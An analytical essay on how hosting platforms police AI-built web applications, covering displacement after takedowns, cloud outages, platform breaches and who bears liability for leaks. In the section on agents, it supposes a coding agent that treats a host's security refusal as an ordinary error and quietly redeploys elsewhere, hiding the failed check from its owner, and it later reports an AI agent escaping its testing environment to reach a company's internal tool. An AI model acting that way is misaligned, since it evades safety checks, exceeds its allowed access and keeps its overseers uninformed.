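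Hundreds of millions of iPhones block every app that Apple hasn't approved. A web host can't impose a rule like that because it doesn't control the visitor's device. If Lovable removes a phishing page, a copy on another host still opens normally in every browser, because browsers open pages by default and warn people about a phishing page only after somebody has reported it.

The dispute over guideline 2.5.2 may be more relevant to hosting platforms than the review process is. Vercel runs both a hosting platform and an app builder, v0, so it could one day have to judge a rival app builder whose customers' work it hosts. Like Apple, it would have both a sincere security argument and a commercial motive for restricting the rival.

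Hosts could find it useful to copy Apple's practice of comparing each update with the previous version. If a site that has shown a bakery's price list for a month suddenly starts collecting bank passwords, it should be reviewed further, even if each version would pass a scan by itself. A host is well placed to make this comparison because every new version must be deployed on its machines before anyone can visit it. The comparison would still miss a page that loads its harmful part from somewhere else, a weakness that guideline 2.5.2 is meant to address.

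## Software that avoids or leaves the platform

A host can compare a website's new version with the old one only if it hosts both. Enforcement by platforms depends on coverage, the share of relevant software that passes through the enforcement point. It also depends on displacement, which occurs when blocked software or its makers move somewhere without the control.

### What never reaches a large host

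The clinic's manager could have made her booking tool without an app builder. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide to building health care software, describes three routes: asking a general chatbot for code, using a browser-based service such as Lovable or Replit, and working with an agent such as Claude Code. The browser-based services usually include hosting. On the other two routes, someone has to choose where the program will run, which could be the computer at the clinic's reception desk.

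A program on that computer doesn't use a hosting platform, so a platform's controls don't apply to it. If it only prints tomorrow's appointments from a spreadsheet, strangers on the internet normally can't reach it either, which avoids the most common danger. It could still delete the spreadsheet, or email every patient if it has access to the manager's mailbox. The email provider may then be the only outside company able to stop it. Running a program on a company's own server is riskier, because more people rely on the server and staff may open it to the internet.

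Software on a small or foreign host still passes through a company. Most of these companies are reputable, but they may have only a few employees and no scanner, or be outside the jurisdiction of the government that wrote the rule.

Some hosts sell protection from enforcement. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, describes "bulletproof" hosts as criminal businesses that promise to ignore complaints and police requests. One of them, Virtualine, boasted on a hacking forum about how much abuse it ignored. The FBI seized its web address in October 2026. According to Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, Virtualine had sold customers a promise that after a police request it would move them to another shell company and switch the server back on.

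### How much passes through the large platforms

Nobody seems to have measured what share of agent-built software the large platforms host. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 applications from public GitHub repositories, each written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. About 96% were web applications, which need a host or server before other people can use them, but only 11% of the whole collection had a working public link. The rest may be unfinished, private or running on somebody's own machine. People who publish their code on GitHub are also unlikely to be typical Lovable customers.

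Axios reports that Red Access found the 380,000 public assets while researching employees' unauthorised use of AI. The finding suggests that careless builders gather on a few platforms, but Red Access searched only those platforms' own domains.

A platform's coverage also depends on the rule it enforces. In the sample that Cornelißen describes, about 22% of Lovable projects stored their data in Supabase, the database service Lovable connects to most often. Many of the other projects may be simple pages with no database, so a rule about open tables wouldn't apply to them. Supabase could therefore cover far more than 22% of the Lovable projects to which that rule applies.

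Market share is a poor substitute for these missing figures because it usually measures revenue. A bank may pay a cloud provider millions of dollars a year for a few well-guarded applications, while a phishing page on a free plan brings in no revenue. Suppose one host earns 60% of the industry's revenue and hosts 30% of the phishing pages, while a tiny host earns 0.1% and hosts 15%. A rule that binds only the large host would cover 30% of the phishing pages, half of what its market share suggests.

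*One Step Ahead*, a report by the security company Recorded Future on one abuse-tolerant host, compares the malicious activity on a host's network with the number of internet addresses the host controls. This is a better measure than revenue because it identifies small hosts that cause a lot of trouble, which a regulator looking only at revenue would probably miss.

### The same control on two groups

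A simple formula combines coverage and displacement with detection, the share of harmful software passing through the platform that it catches and stops:

**harm prevented = coverage × detection × (1 − displacement)**

The earlier phishing example, in which platforms prevented 24% of the pages, used the same calculation. Here it is for careless builders and determined offenders, again with invented numbers:

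| Group | Coverage | Detection | Displacement | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless builders | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 53% |
| Determined offenders | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8% |

Platforms detect offenders less often because offenders hide what they are doing, but most of the gap comes from displacement to other hosts. Someone whose fake bank page fails a check will put it up elsewhere, which the clinic's manager has no reason to do with an open appointment book.

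Preventing harm from the two groups therefore calls for different improvements. With careless builders, raising detection from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the harm prevented from 53% to 68%. With offenders, even perfect coverage and detection would prevent only 20% if displacement stayed at 0.8, whereas cutting displacement to 0.6 would double the harm prevented from 8% to 16%.

The 70% detection rate for careless software may be too high. Deng and colleagues audited 200 of the applications that were online and found 339 access-control flaws, 261 of them in server code and only one in a configuration file. They may have counted missing database rules as server code, but a platform that checks only its own settings would still miss many of the flaws.

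The formula also assumes that software does as much harm after it moves as it did before, and that nobody replaces the offenders who give up. Neither assumption holds in the studies of actual takedowns.

### What happened when police and companies stepped in

The most detailed evidence concerns attack-for-hire sites, or "booters". Customers pay a few dollars a month to flood somebody else's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 large booters, with help from companies including Cloudflare and the registrar Namecheap.

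For *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues ran the page that the seized addresses led to, so they could count the people who still tried to visit. They also checked 207 booters every Monday and compared four separate records of attacks.

Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back. The other 25 reopened at new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but the new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the seized ones had. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks, as new booters opened. The police action may not have caused the whole fall, since attacks often drop around Christmas. Two major booters, responsible for over half of the attacks that booters reported, stayed open.

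Displacement in this case was 52% measured by sites, 10–20% by visits and, after six weeks, roughly 100% by attacks. Attacks are the measure that matters to victims. If they fell by 30% for six weeks and then returned to normal, the seizures prevented about 3.5% of a year's total.

A second round in May 2023 had even less effect. The FBI took 13 addresses from 11 booters, nine of which it had targeted before. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. American registrars had handled 88% of the addresses in the first round but only 69% in the second. The first round may have driven operators away from the registrars that the FBI could reach most easily, though 13 addresses are too few to prove a trend.

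*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) studied the FBI's 2018 seizure of 15 booters, which are sites that sell DDoS attacks. It found that one was back among the world's million most popular sites within three days, using a domain that had been registered six months before the seizure and never used. The trade continues. Fadilpašić (2026), in *NightmareStresser group responsible for thousands of DDOS attacks has domains seized*, reports that the US Justice Department seized two more domains this September.

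Results for malware vary more. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) tracked three malware distribution networks that police tried to take down in 2015 and 2016. Activity on two dropped sharply at first, but later results were mixed. The third, Dridex, kept growing even while investigators were diverting some of its traffic.

#### A forum that companies dropped

Companies acting without the police have had a longer-lasting effect in at least one case. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) studied Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, using a copy of its 10 million public posts and estimates of its traffic. Cloudflare stopped shielding the forum from flood attacks in September 2022, and other infrastructure companies dropped or blocked it over the next two months.

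The forum went offline twice, for about a week each time. Many of its members moved to the messaging service Telegram and came back when the forum reopened. It ended up with a hosting company that its owner had founded. At the end of 2022, posts, active users and traffic were still down by about half. Around 87% of casual users had left, but half of the core members had stayed.

This is close to the split in the table, except that the casual users of Kiwi Farms didn't care enough to follow the forum when it moved, whereas the clinic's manager is careless. The study ends four months after Cloudflare's decision, so it can't show whether the fall was permanent.

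#### A host that changed its name

Governments can also act against hosting companies. In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned one, Stark Industries, for enabling Russian cyberattacks. Recorded Future found that the company had started moving its Russian network to another firm in April, and that the press had published the plan for sanctions 12 days before they took effect. Nine days after the sanctions took effect, the business had a new name and a new legal owner, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm. Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective.

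Several security companies traced the move through public network records (webhosting.today, 2026). The sanctions had also missed a second Dutch company that supplied part of the network, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025).

In May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men and seized 800 servers from the two Dutch companies. One of the men denies wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*. Servers are much harder to replace than a company name, but the seizure came a year after the sanctions, and it is unclear how much of the malicious activity has since moved elsewhere.

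### Who pays the higher costs

Supporters of enforcement can reply that a control can be useful without reaching everyone, because it makes offending harder and some people give up. Nearly half of the booters in the first round gave up. One operator offered the site's source code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work. The operators who continued had to compensate customers for lost time and rebuild their audience.

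But raising each offender's costs doesn't guarantee less harm. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) finds that the decline of the old bulletproof hosts has made room for newer ones, because criminals still want the service. Vu and colleagues mention a cheaper approach that aimed to reduce demand instead. From late 2017, British police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning would-be booter customers that booter attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those on other countries kept rising, though the effect faded soon after the advertisements ended.

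Critics' stronger objection is that strict controls may drive away honest builders. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 small applications on one host expose private data, compared with 10% on a cheaper host with no safe defaults. The first host introduces a strict check that cuts its rate to 0.5% but is so annoying that 5,000 customers move to the cheaper host.

- Before the check, 1,000 applications expose data.
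- Afterwards, 475 do so at the first host and 500 at the cheaper one, for a total of 975.

The first host could truthfully say it had cut exposures by more than half, even though the public was barely safer. If 6,000 customers had left, the total would have risen to 1,070.

It is unknown how many builders would leave. In *Shift-Up* (2026), a study of ways to develop software with AI, a developer used Lovable to get an application online in a couple of prompts. *Shift-Up* found that Lovable's guardrails limited the developer's choices and that hosting the application elsewhere would mean changing tools. The researchers took the application no further than a prototype. The restrictions that make an app-building platform hard to leave can therefore also deter people with bigger plans from starting there.

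### What agents change

Moving the clinic's booking tool to a new host used to require a programmer to copy the database, replace whatever worked only on the old host, reconnect the sign-in system and redirect the web address. An agent can now do much of this from a one-sentence request. No study appears to have measured how much time or money that saves.

Professional offenders probably gain the least from agents, because they could already move quickly. In 2023, the nine booters that the FBI seized twice typically had a new site running an hour after registering its address. Agents make a bigger difference to people who previously couldn't move their software at all, such as an amateur fraudster or a clinic manager who is tired of security warnings.

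An agent can move software to a new host more easily than it can bring the software's users along. Booters lost most of their visitors when they changed web address, and the clinic would have to tell 3,000 patients where to book. A phishing page has no regular visitors to lose, because its victims follow links sent by email. Google could also still revoke the booking tool's access to the manager's mailbox after a move.

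The person responsible may not know that the software has moved to another host. An agent told to put the booking tool online could treat one host's refusal as an ordinary error and try the next host. Services like Stripe Projects, which let an agent open accounts with several companies, would make this easier. The manager would see a working tool and never learn that a check had found her appointment book open. If this raised displacement among careless builders from 0.05 to 0.3, the harm prevented would fall from 53% to 39%.

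A host can make an agent less likely to move a refused tool to another host by sending a complete repair with the refusal, so that fixing the fault takes less work than moving. The host should also email the owner directly, in case the agent moves the tool anyway.

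## When many applications depend on one platform

A platform that hosts more applications can protect more of them, but its faults also affect more of them. A broken control may block legitimate software. An intruder who breaks into the platform may use it to get into customers' applications. Customers who want to avoid these risks may find it too expensive to leave.

### When a control breaks

On June 12, 2025, a fault in a system that checks whether requests are allowed disrupted much of Google Cloud. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a ticketing company that uses Google Cloud, reproduces Google's incident report. Requests to Google Cloud's APIs go through a system called Service Control, which checks that each one is authorised and within the customer's quota, a limit on use. It failed like this:

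1. On May 29, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. Nothing went wrong, because the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change.
2. On June 12, a policy of that kind entered the system with some fields left blank. Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds.
3. In each region, Service Control tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.
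4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty part within 40. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google's status page was down too, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. According to BTW Media, Google said the fault didn't directly affect streaming and rented infrastructure that was already running. Ventrata's own systems were running, but it had trouble taking online orders and payments.

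Cloudflare's outage on December 5, 2025, began with work to protect customers from the React2Shell vulnerability. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its firewall could hold 128 kilobytes of a request for inspection, and that engineers were gradually raising this to one megabyte to match the limit in Next.js. When they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, they turned it off, since customers' traffic didn't depend on it. They made this change through a different system, which updates every server within seconds. The change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of Cloudflare's software, and the affected servers began answering every request with an error.

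The outage lasted about 25 minutes and hit customers who account for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. It affected only customers who ran the older software and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules, so an affected customer would have stayed online without those rules.

The outage came from a non-urgent change that Cloudflare sent to its whole network at once, even though it had released the urgent change gradually and without damage. Google had made much the same mistake, releasing code in stages but sending policies everywhere at once. Cloudflare already knew about the danger because an outage on November 18 had also followed a security change that spread across its whole network. It had promised customers a safer system after that outage but hadn't finished it. It later put its staff on a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small".

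Sending every new rule to a small share of servers first would have limited both outages. It would delay protection for everyone else, which matters when attackers start within hours, but a few minutes would often be enough to notice that servers are crashing.

### Failing open and failing closed

Every control needs a rule for when its check can't run. A control that fails open lets requests through unchecked, and one that fails closed refuses them. After its outage, Google promised to make Service Control's checks fail open. Cloudflare plans to fall back on the last settings that worked or let traffic through without scoring it, and some of its services will probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

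Failing open is sensible for a quota, since the worst result is that a few customers exceed their allowance for an hour. It would be a bad choice for the rule that keeps the clinic's records private. Some patients have to phone if the booking tool is offline for 25 minutes, but if the records are open for that long, a stranger can copy all 3,000 of them, and the clinic can't get the copies back.

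| Check that has stopped working | If it fails open | If it fails closed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage quota | Some customers exceed their limits | Applications stop | Open |
| Filter for attacks | Attacks reach unpatched applications | Every site behind the filter goes offline | Depends on what the site stores |
| Scan before deployment | Unscanned versions go online | New versions wait while old ones keep running | Closed, with an emergency override |
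| Access to patient records | Strangers may read them | Patients can't book | Closed |

Without an override like Google's, a scanner that failed closed could have stopped customers from releasing the React2Shell patch. But if the scanner fails open, an attacker who knows this can try to break the check. The platform should choose between the two for customers like the clinic's manager, who would not understand the question.

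### Controls that stop the wrong customer

Neither setting helps when a control runs normally but produces the wrong result. *Incident Report* (Over, 2026) describes such a failure at Railway, a hosting company, on February 11, 2026. New anti-fraud rules shut down about 3% of the platform's services, including customers' databases. Railway had tested the rules away from customers, then run them on the live platform without enforcing them, and they looked accurate in both trials.

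Engineers noticed the shutdowns 14 minutes after turning the rules on and reversed the change 9 minutes later. Full recovery took nearly four hours from the start. During the outage, Railway's dashboard still showed some stopped applications as active, so a customer who checked it might have looked for the fault in their own code.

Three months later, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended many customers' accounts without warning, including Railway's, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). Google restored the account about ten minutes after Railway identified the problem, but the outage lasted around eight hours because disks, servers and network connections each had to recover separately.

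Railway's services on its own machines and at Amazon kept running, but its network used a directory at Google to find them. When the network's stored copies of the directory expired, every application on Railway became unreachable, whichever cloud it was on. GitHub then limited the burst of requests from Railway's recovering systems, which temporarily blocked some logins and all new builds.

TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Railway has over three million users and around 10 million services, and that Google suspended its account after suspicious activity. Railway published its account of events before Google had finished its review, so the reason for the suspension may be more complicated. As InfoQ (2026) points out, companies often spread their systems across several regions of one cloud, which protects them if a data centre fails but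 not if the provider suspends their account.

The case for requiring a person to confirm a suspension is much stronger when the customer is itself a host. Wrongly suspending the clinic affects 3,000 patients, while doing the same to Railway affects millions of people who have no contract with Google and can't appeal to it.

### Breaches that could reach every customer

A flaw in an identity platform can be worse than one in a hosting platform, because it can give an attacker access to whatever the identity platform protects. In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema describes a flaw in Microsoft Entra ID (CVE-2025-55241) that could have given an attacker control of nearly every organisation using it.

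Entra keeps each organisation's users and permissions in a separate "tenant". Microsoft's own services used an undocumented kind of token to act on behalf of users, and an old interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Mollema could use a token from a test tenant to pose as an administrator in another. An attacker would also have needed the target's tenant ID, which is public, and a user's internal number, which a program could guess in minutes or hours.

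An attacker posing as an administrator could have created accounts, read email and granted any application any permission. Microsoft's requirement for an administrator's approval would not have stopped the attacker. None of the organisation's security settings could have blocked the attacker's token, and nobody could have revoked it during the 24 hours it was valid.

Mollema tested the flaw only in tenants he was allowed to use and reported it on July 14, 2025. Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later and found no sign of abuse in its internal data. That is fairly good evidence that nobody took over a tenant, because changes usually leave a record. The evidence that nobody read a tenant's data is weaker, because reading users' details through the old interface left no trace in the victim's logs.

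The app builder Base44 had a simpler flaw. In July 2025 Wiz found that anyone could register for a private application there, including one meant only for a company's staff, by using an ID visible in the application's web address. Wiz confirmed the problem in several companies' applications, some of which handled personal data and human resources. Base44's owner, Wix, fixed it within 24 hours and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

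Base44's customers didn't have to do anything when the platform fixed its sign-in flaw. If each of them had built a separate sign-in system with the same mistake, every one would have needed its own repair, and many owners would never have heard about the problem. Wiz, which sells security products, emphasises that one flaw in a shared platform puts every application on it at risk, but a shared platform also allows one repair to protect them all.

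In April, intruders took customers' data from Vercel. Vercel (2026) traces the incident to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. The attackers used their access to Context.ai to take over the employee's Google work account and then the employee's Vercel account. From there they reached customers' environment variables, which are settings that a host passes to an application when it runs and often include secret keys. CyberScoop reports that the security firm Hudson Rock traced the breach further back, to a Context.ai employee who picked up password-stealing malware in February while searching for ways to cheat in the game Roblox.

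The attackers decrypted variables that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive". Vercel says this affected a limited subset of customers and a few more accounts it found later. TechRadar's *'We've identified a security incident'* notes that Vercel didn't say how many customers were affected. Vercel and several partners found no tampering with the software packages Vercel publishes. Such tampering could have spread the attack far beyond Vercel's own customers. The company closed the incident on October 16.

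Keeping keys out of an application's code is good practice, but it puts many customers' keys in one store, which needs very good protection. Vercel gave the stronger protection only to customers who asked for it, and has since announced stronger defaults. It warned victims that deleting their projects would not stop stolen keys from working, so they had to replace each key at the service that issued it.

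Railway had a larger breach in October 2026. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who partly escaped the isolation around a build and read a file containing a credential for Railway's build servers. The credential should have worked only for tasks such as storing finished builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it and revealed information about other customers' builds. The attacker also copied much of Railway's own source code and used AI agents to search it for further weaknesses.

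The attacker obtained and decrypted secrets from at most 1.85% of Railway workspaces, or about 100,000, in the roughly 26 hours between the first successful exploit and the attacker's final removal. Railway believes the aim was to steal and resell credentials for AI services. To contain the attack, it halted builds twice and signed out every user, which interrupted the work of many customers whose secrets were safe.

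### One large host or a thousand small ones

If a platform hosts a million applications and has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes all of them, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 applications a year. The expected loss is the same if the applications are spread over 1,000 independent hosts, each with 1,000 applications and the same 1% chance of a total breach. On average, ten of those hosts are breached each year, exposing 10,000 applications.

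The platform loses no applications in 99 years out of 100 and all of them in the remaining year. The small hosts lose some applications almost every year, but their combined losses would exceed 18,000 in fewer than one year in 100.

Small hosts may well be less secure than a large platform, so the table also gives them higher chances of a breach:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a breach at each host | Average yearly loss | Loss in a 1-in-100 bad year |
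|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 small hosts | 1% | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 small hosts | 3% | 30,000 | 43,000 |
| 1,000 small hosts | 10% | 100,000 | 123,000 |

If only the average number of exposed applications matters, the platform is the better choice once the small hosts' risk exceeds 1%. At 10%, the small hosts expose ten times as many applications on average as the platform does, but they are still the better choice if avoiding a catastrophe matters most.

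Suppose each application lost in a mass breach does *k* times the usual harm. The platform's expected yearly harm is then 10,000 × *k*, and the small hosts' is 1,000,000 × *p*, where *p* is their yearly breach risk. The two are equal when *p* = *k* × 1%. If *k* is 3, small hosts are safer as long as their yearly breach risk is below 3%.

The right value of *k* depends on the kind of failure. It is probably above 1 for outages, because patients can't try another clinic when every clinic in a city loses its booking system on the same morning. It could be below 1 for stolen records, since a thief with a million databases may not have time to exploit most of them.

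Both halves of the example are also too simple. A breach of a large platform may not expose every application on it. If each breach exposed 1.85% of the million applications, Railway's upper figure, the annual chance of a breach would have to be 54% for the average loss to reach 10,000 applications a year. Good isolation between customers can therefore limit the damage in a bad year as much as splitting up the platform would.

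Small hosts aren't independent of one another. They often run the same software and rent from the same clouds, so a flaw like React2Shell could expose hundreds of them in one week. They also face the same attackers. In October 2026, around the time of Railway's breach, Lojo (2026) reported a breach at another hosting company in *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts*. By early November, Arghire (2026) had described breaches at three more companies in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, and linked the wave to stolen AI credentials and attack tools that use AI. In December, attackers disrupted services at the hosting company Acquia and took configuration data from customers' environments, according to Arghire (2026) in *Acquia Data Breach Puts Customer Credentials at Risk*.

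One of these incidents had a different cause. WorkOS, which supplies sign-in systems meant to control unauthorised software, reported that a security researcher's AI agent had escaped its testing environment and accessed one of the company's internal tools (*Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, 2026).

### The cost of leaving

A customer who no longer trusts a platform can leave if they can afford to move. For example, a company might save $1,000 a month at another host but need 200 hours of engineering work, at $100 an hour, to move there. The move would cost $20,000 and take 20 months to pay for itself. If an AI agent did half the work at almost no cost, that would fall to about 10 months. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk of breaking something during the move, which may worry the company more than the cost.

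Switching is hardest for customers who have built on features that only one provider offers. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Here the term means a powerful company that needs special rules, whereas Kraakman uses it for companies that can stop misconduct. According to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*, the Commission found that proprietary technical features make it difficult to switch away from either provider. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) adds that the Commission considers them the EU's two largest cloud providers, with a leading position for nearly two decades.

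Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which will require them to make customers' data easier to move and let customers switch between software services offered through their clouds (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A third investigation, into how well the DMA suits cloud computing, is still open.

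In July 2025, an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow the authority to impose rules on each company individually.

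These shares measure spending, not how many applications would fail together. Railway's customers, for example, may have paid Google nothing and still gone offline when Google suspended an account.

Easier switching could weaken platform enforcement, mainly by helping agents that change hosts after a failed security check. Even so, regulators would do more harm than good if they kept millions of honest customers locked in to make a security check harder to avoid. A platform can give a departing customer all their data and a list of the faults it found, and the next host's agent could fix those first.

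### Whether mandatory controls favour large platforms

Any control with a high fixed cost favours a large host. Suppose a law requires hosts to have security staff on duty day and night and to pay for a yearly audit, which together cost $2 million a year. A host with a million applications pays $2 for each, but a host with 10,000 pays $200, more than many of its customers would be willing to pay. The smaller host may close or become a reseller for the large host, and its applications would then share the large host's outages and breaches.

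Large platforms can reply that security is cheaper at scale. Railway's engineers worked in shifts for more than a day to remove one attacker, which a host with four employees couldn't have done. Cloudflare could give its React2Shell filter to customers who paid nothing, because writing the filter takes about the same work for one site as for a million. A rule that kept applications on small hosts to protect competition might leave the applications' users less safe.

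This is a good argument for sharing security work, but it doesn't follow that the applications must all run in the same place. A small host can buy scanning, filtering and sign-in from specialists. However, if a thousand small hosts put the same company's filter in front of their sites, all those sites will go offline when the filter breaks. The hosts could limit this risk by choosing filters they can switch off quickly, but their sites would be unprotected while the filter was off.

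How much a rule favours large platforms also depends on what it requires. Blocking public access to new database tables by default costs almost nothing per application, and a small host can use the same database software as a large one. Checking every customer's identity or having people review suspicious applications costs far more, although some of that cost grows with the number of customers. A regulator could therefore require safe defaults from every host, but require identity checks and human review only from hosts above a certain size.

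Small hosts should still have some duties, because offenders would gather on them if they were exempt from everything. Large platforms could reasonably have additional duties, such as releasing new rules in stages, keeping their outage page on separate systems, and having a person confirm any suspension that would take down thousands of other people's applications.

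## Who sets the rules and who is liable

After two Replit employees found 170 Lovable applications with open databases in 2025, Lovable replied that protecting the data was its customers' job. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) still labels the flaw "Disputed" for this reason. If Lovable is right, it has no obligation to make its customers' applications safer, and nobody can hold it responsible for leaving them open.

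### Lovable's case for leaving security to customers

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since August, favor the company by making customers responsible for the applications they build and for reviewing whatever the AI writes. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the customer decides what data to collect and who should see it, and Lovable can't always tell a public price list from a private appointment book.

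Matt Palmer, one of the two people who found the problem, had a commercial reason to embarrass a competitor, but his evidence is hard to dismiss. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) writes that he told Lovable about the problem on March 21, 2025, and got an acknowledgement but no further answer. In May he went back to Linkable, a paid site that he says a Lovable employee maintained, and could still add a record to its database falsely showing that he had paid. If someone at Lovable couldn't set the access rules correctly, the clinic's manager was unlikely to manage it.

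Lovable's own promises also weakened its case. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Lovable told users their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure" while recommending a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti thinks an app builder could fairly refuse responsibility for its customers' security, but not while promising them that their sites are secure. Lovable's position had changed little by March 2026, when Taimur Khan's findings about the educational app became public. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, Lovable told reporters that every project came with a free scan and that acting on the results was up to the developer.

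Other app builders divide the work in much the same way. Replit now publishes a list of duties that makes Replit responsible for generating code and the customer responsible for checking that it is correct and secure. It advises customers to read the code, especially the parts that handle sign-in and data, although its chief executive, Amjad Masad, criticised Lovable in 2025 by saying, "We can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs." Replit itself handles backups, filters attacks and detects vulnerable libraries, among other duties. Bubble tells customers that their app's security is "ultimately in your hands".

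### Shared responsibility and the cheapest way to prevent a leak

App builders took this division from the cloud industry. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. The boundary depends on the service. A customer who rents a bare server has to update its operating system. Amazon does that for a customer who only stores files, but the customer still decides who can open them.

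This makes sense for a bank with a security department. ISACA's *Cloud Security Breaches* extends this reasoning to conclude that a customer who skips an optional setting is liable for the result, because the provider offered the option. By that rule, the clinic manager would be at fault for not changing a setting she had never heard of.

Rich (2024), in *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, argues that providers share the blame when their defaults make a mistake likely. He considers Amazon partly responsible for a large breach at the bank Capital One, because Amazon later introduced settings that would have made the bank's mistakes less likely. Rich also sees a commercial motive for safer defaults, since a customer's breach puts the provider's name in headlines regardless of the contract's terms. This gives providers a real incentive, but only to prevent leaks that reach the news,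 so Lovable's reputation would not suffer if a stranger copied one clinic's appointment book unnoticed.

Google promotes an alternative called "shared fate", in which the provider supplies secure defaults and ready-made designs and helps customers use them. Dark Reading's *Why Shared Fate Is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk* presents this as a response to the ways shared responsibility fails. Customers get more help under shared fate, but it doesn't necessarily change who pays for a leak.

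A legal principle holds that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose an app builder spends $500,000 to design and support a safer default that protects 100,000 applications, or $5 per application. Having a specialist review each application for $200 instead would cost the owners $20 million in total, and many would skip the review.

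Deng and colleagues audited 200 applications built by AI agents and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. Of the remedies they tried, the most effective were asking the agent for production-ready software and adding security measures to the "harness", the software around the model that directs its work. Neither removed the problem. But an app builder controls the harness and can add the request for production-ready software to every customer's prompt, whereas the clinic's manager would have to know to ask for it.

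The least-cost avoider isn't always the platform. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research group LawAI, notes that people often disagree about who it is, and suggests that for deliberate misuse it may be the user. Even for a careless leak, the answer depends on the precaution. Lovable can close a table more easily than the manager can, but she can more easily judge whether patients' names belong on a public page. It would be fair to hold Lovable responsible for tables that are open without anyone having chosen that, and the manager responsible for a table she opens after a warning she can understand.

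App builders may not follow good security practice unless they are required to. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) argues that software firms often skip it deliberately to save money and release products sooner. Kraakman made weak private incentives of this kind one of his conditions for imposing liability.

### What the law requires after a leak

Suppose the clinic is in Germany, and a stranger copies the names of its 3,000 patients and the reasons for their visits. The records are personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies first, whatever other laws cover the software.

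| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main effect on the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | In force since 2018 | Duties on the clinic and its suppliers |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Fully in force since February 2024 | Protects hosts until they know of illegal content |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026; most others from December 11, 2027 | Probably none for a browser tool |
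| New Product Liability Directive (EU) | For products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Compensation for some harms, but not for a leak alone |
| Section 230 (US) | Enacted in 1996 | May protect the host of an American clinic |

#### Data protection and Lovable's contract

Lovable's *Data Processing Agreement* makes the customer the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, and Lovable the "processor", who handles it on the customer's behalf. The clinic would therefore be the first to answer to the regulator and its patients. But the GDPR also gives processors their own duties, including protecting data, which Lovable can't remove by contract. Patients can claim compensation from a processor that fails in those duties.

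The contract could still be expensive for the clinic. Lovable's terms prohibit sensitive data, including health information covered by US privacy law, unless the customer's plan or a separate agreement allows it. A customer who breaks this rule must cover any resulting claims against Lovable. The manager may have broken it with her first booking. She had told Lovable's agent in her request that she ran a physiotherapy clinic, so Lovable could have warned her before it wrote any code.

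Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2025), since replaced, limited the company's total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A clinic with 3,000 patients that paid $25 a month could have recovered at most $300 from Lovable.

#### The Digital Services Act

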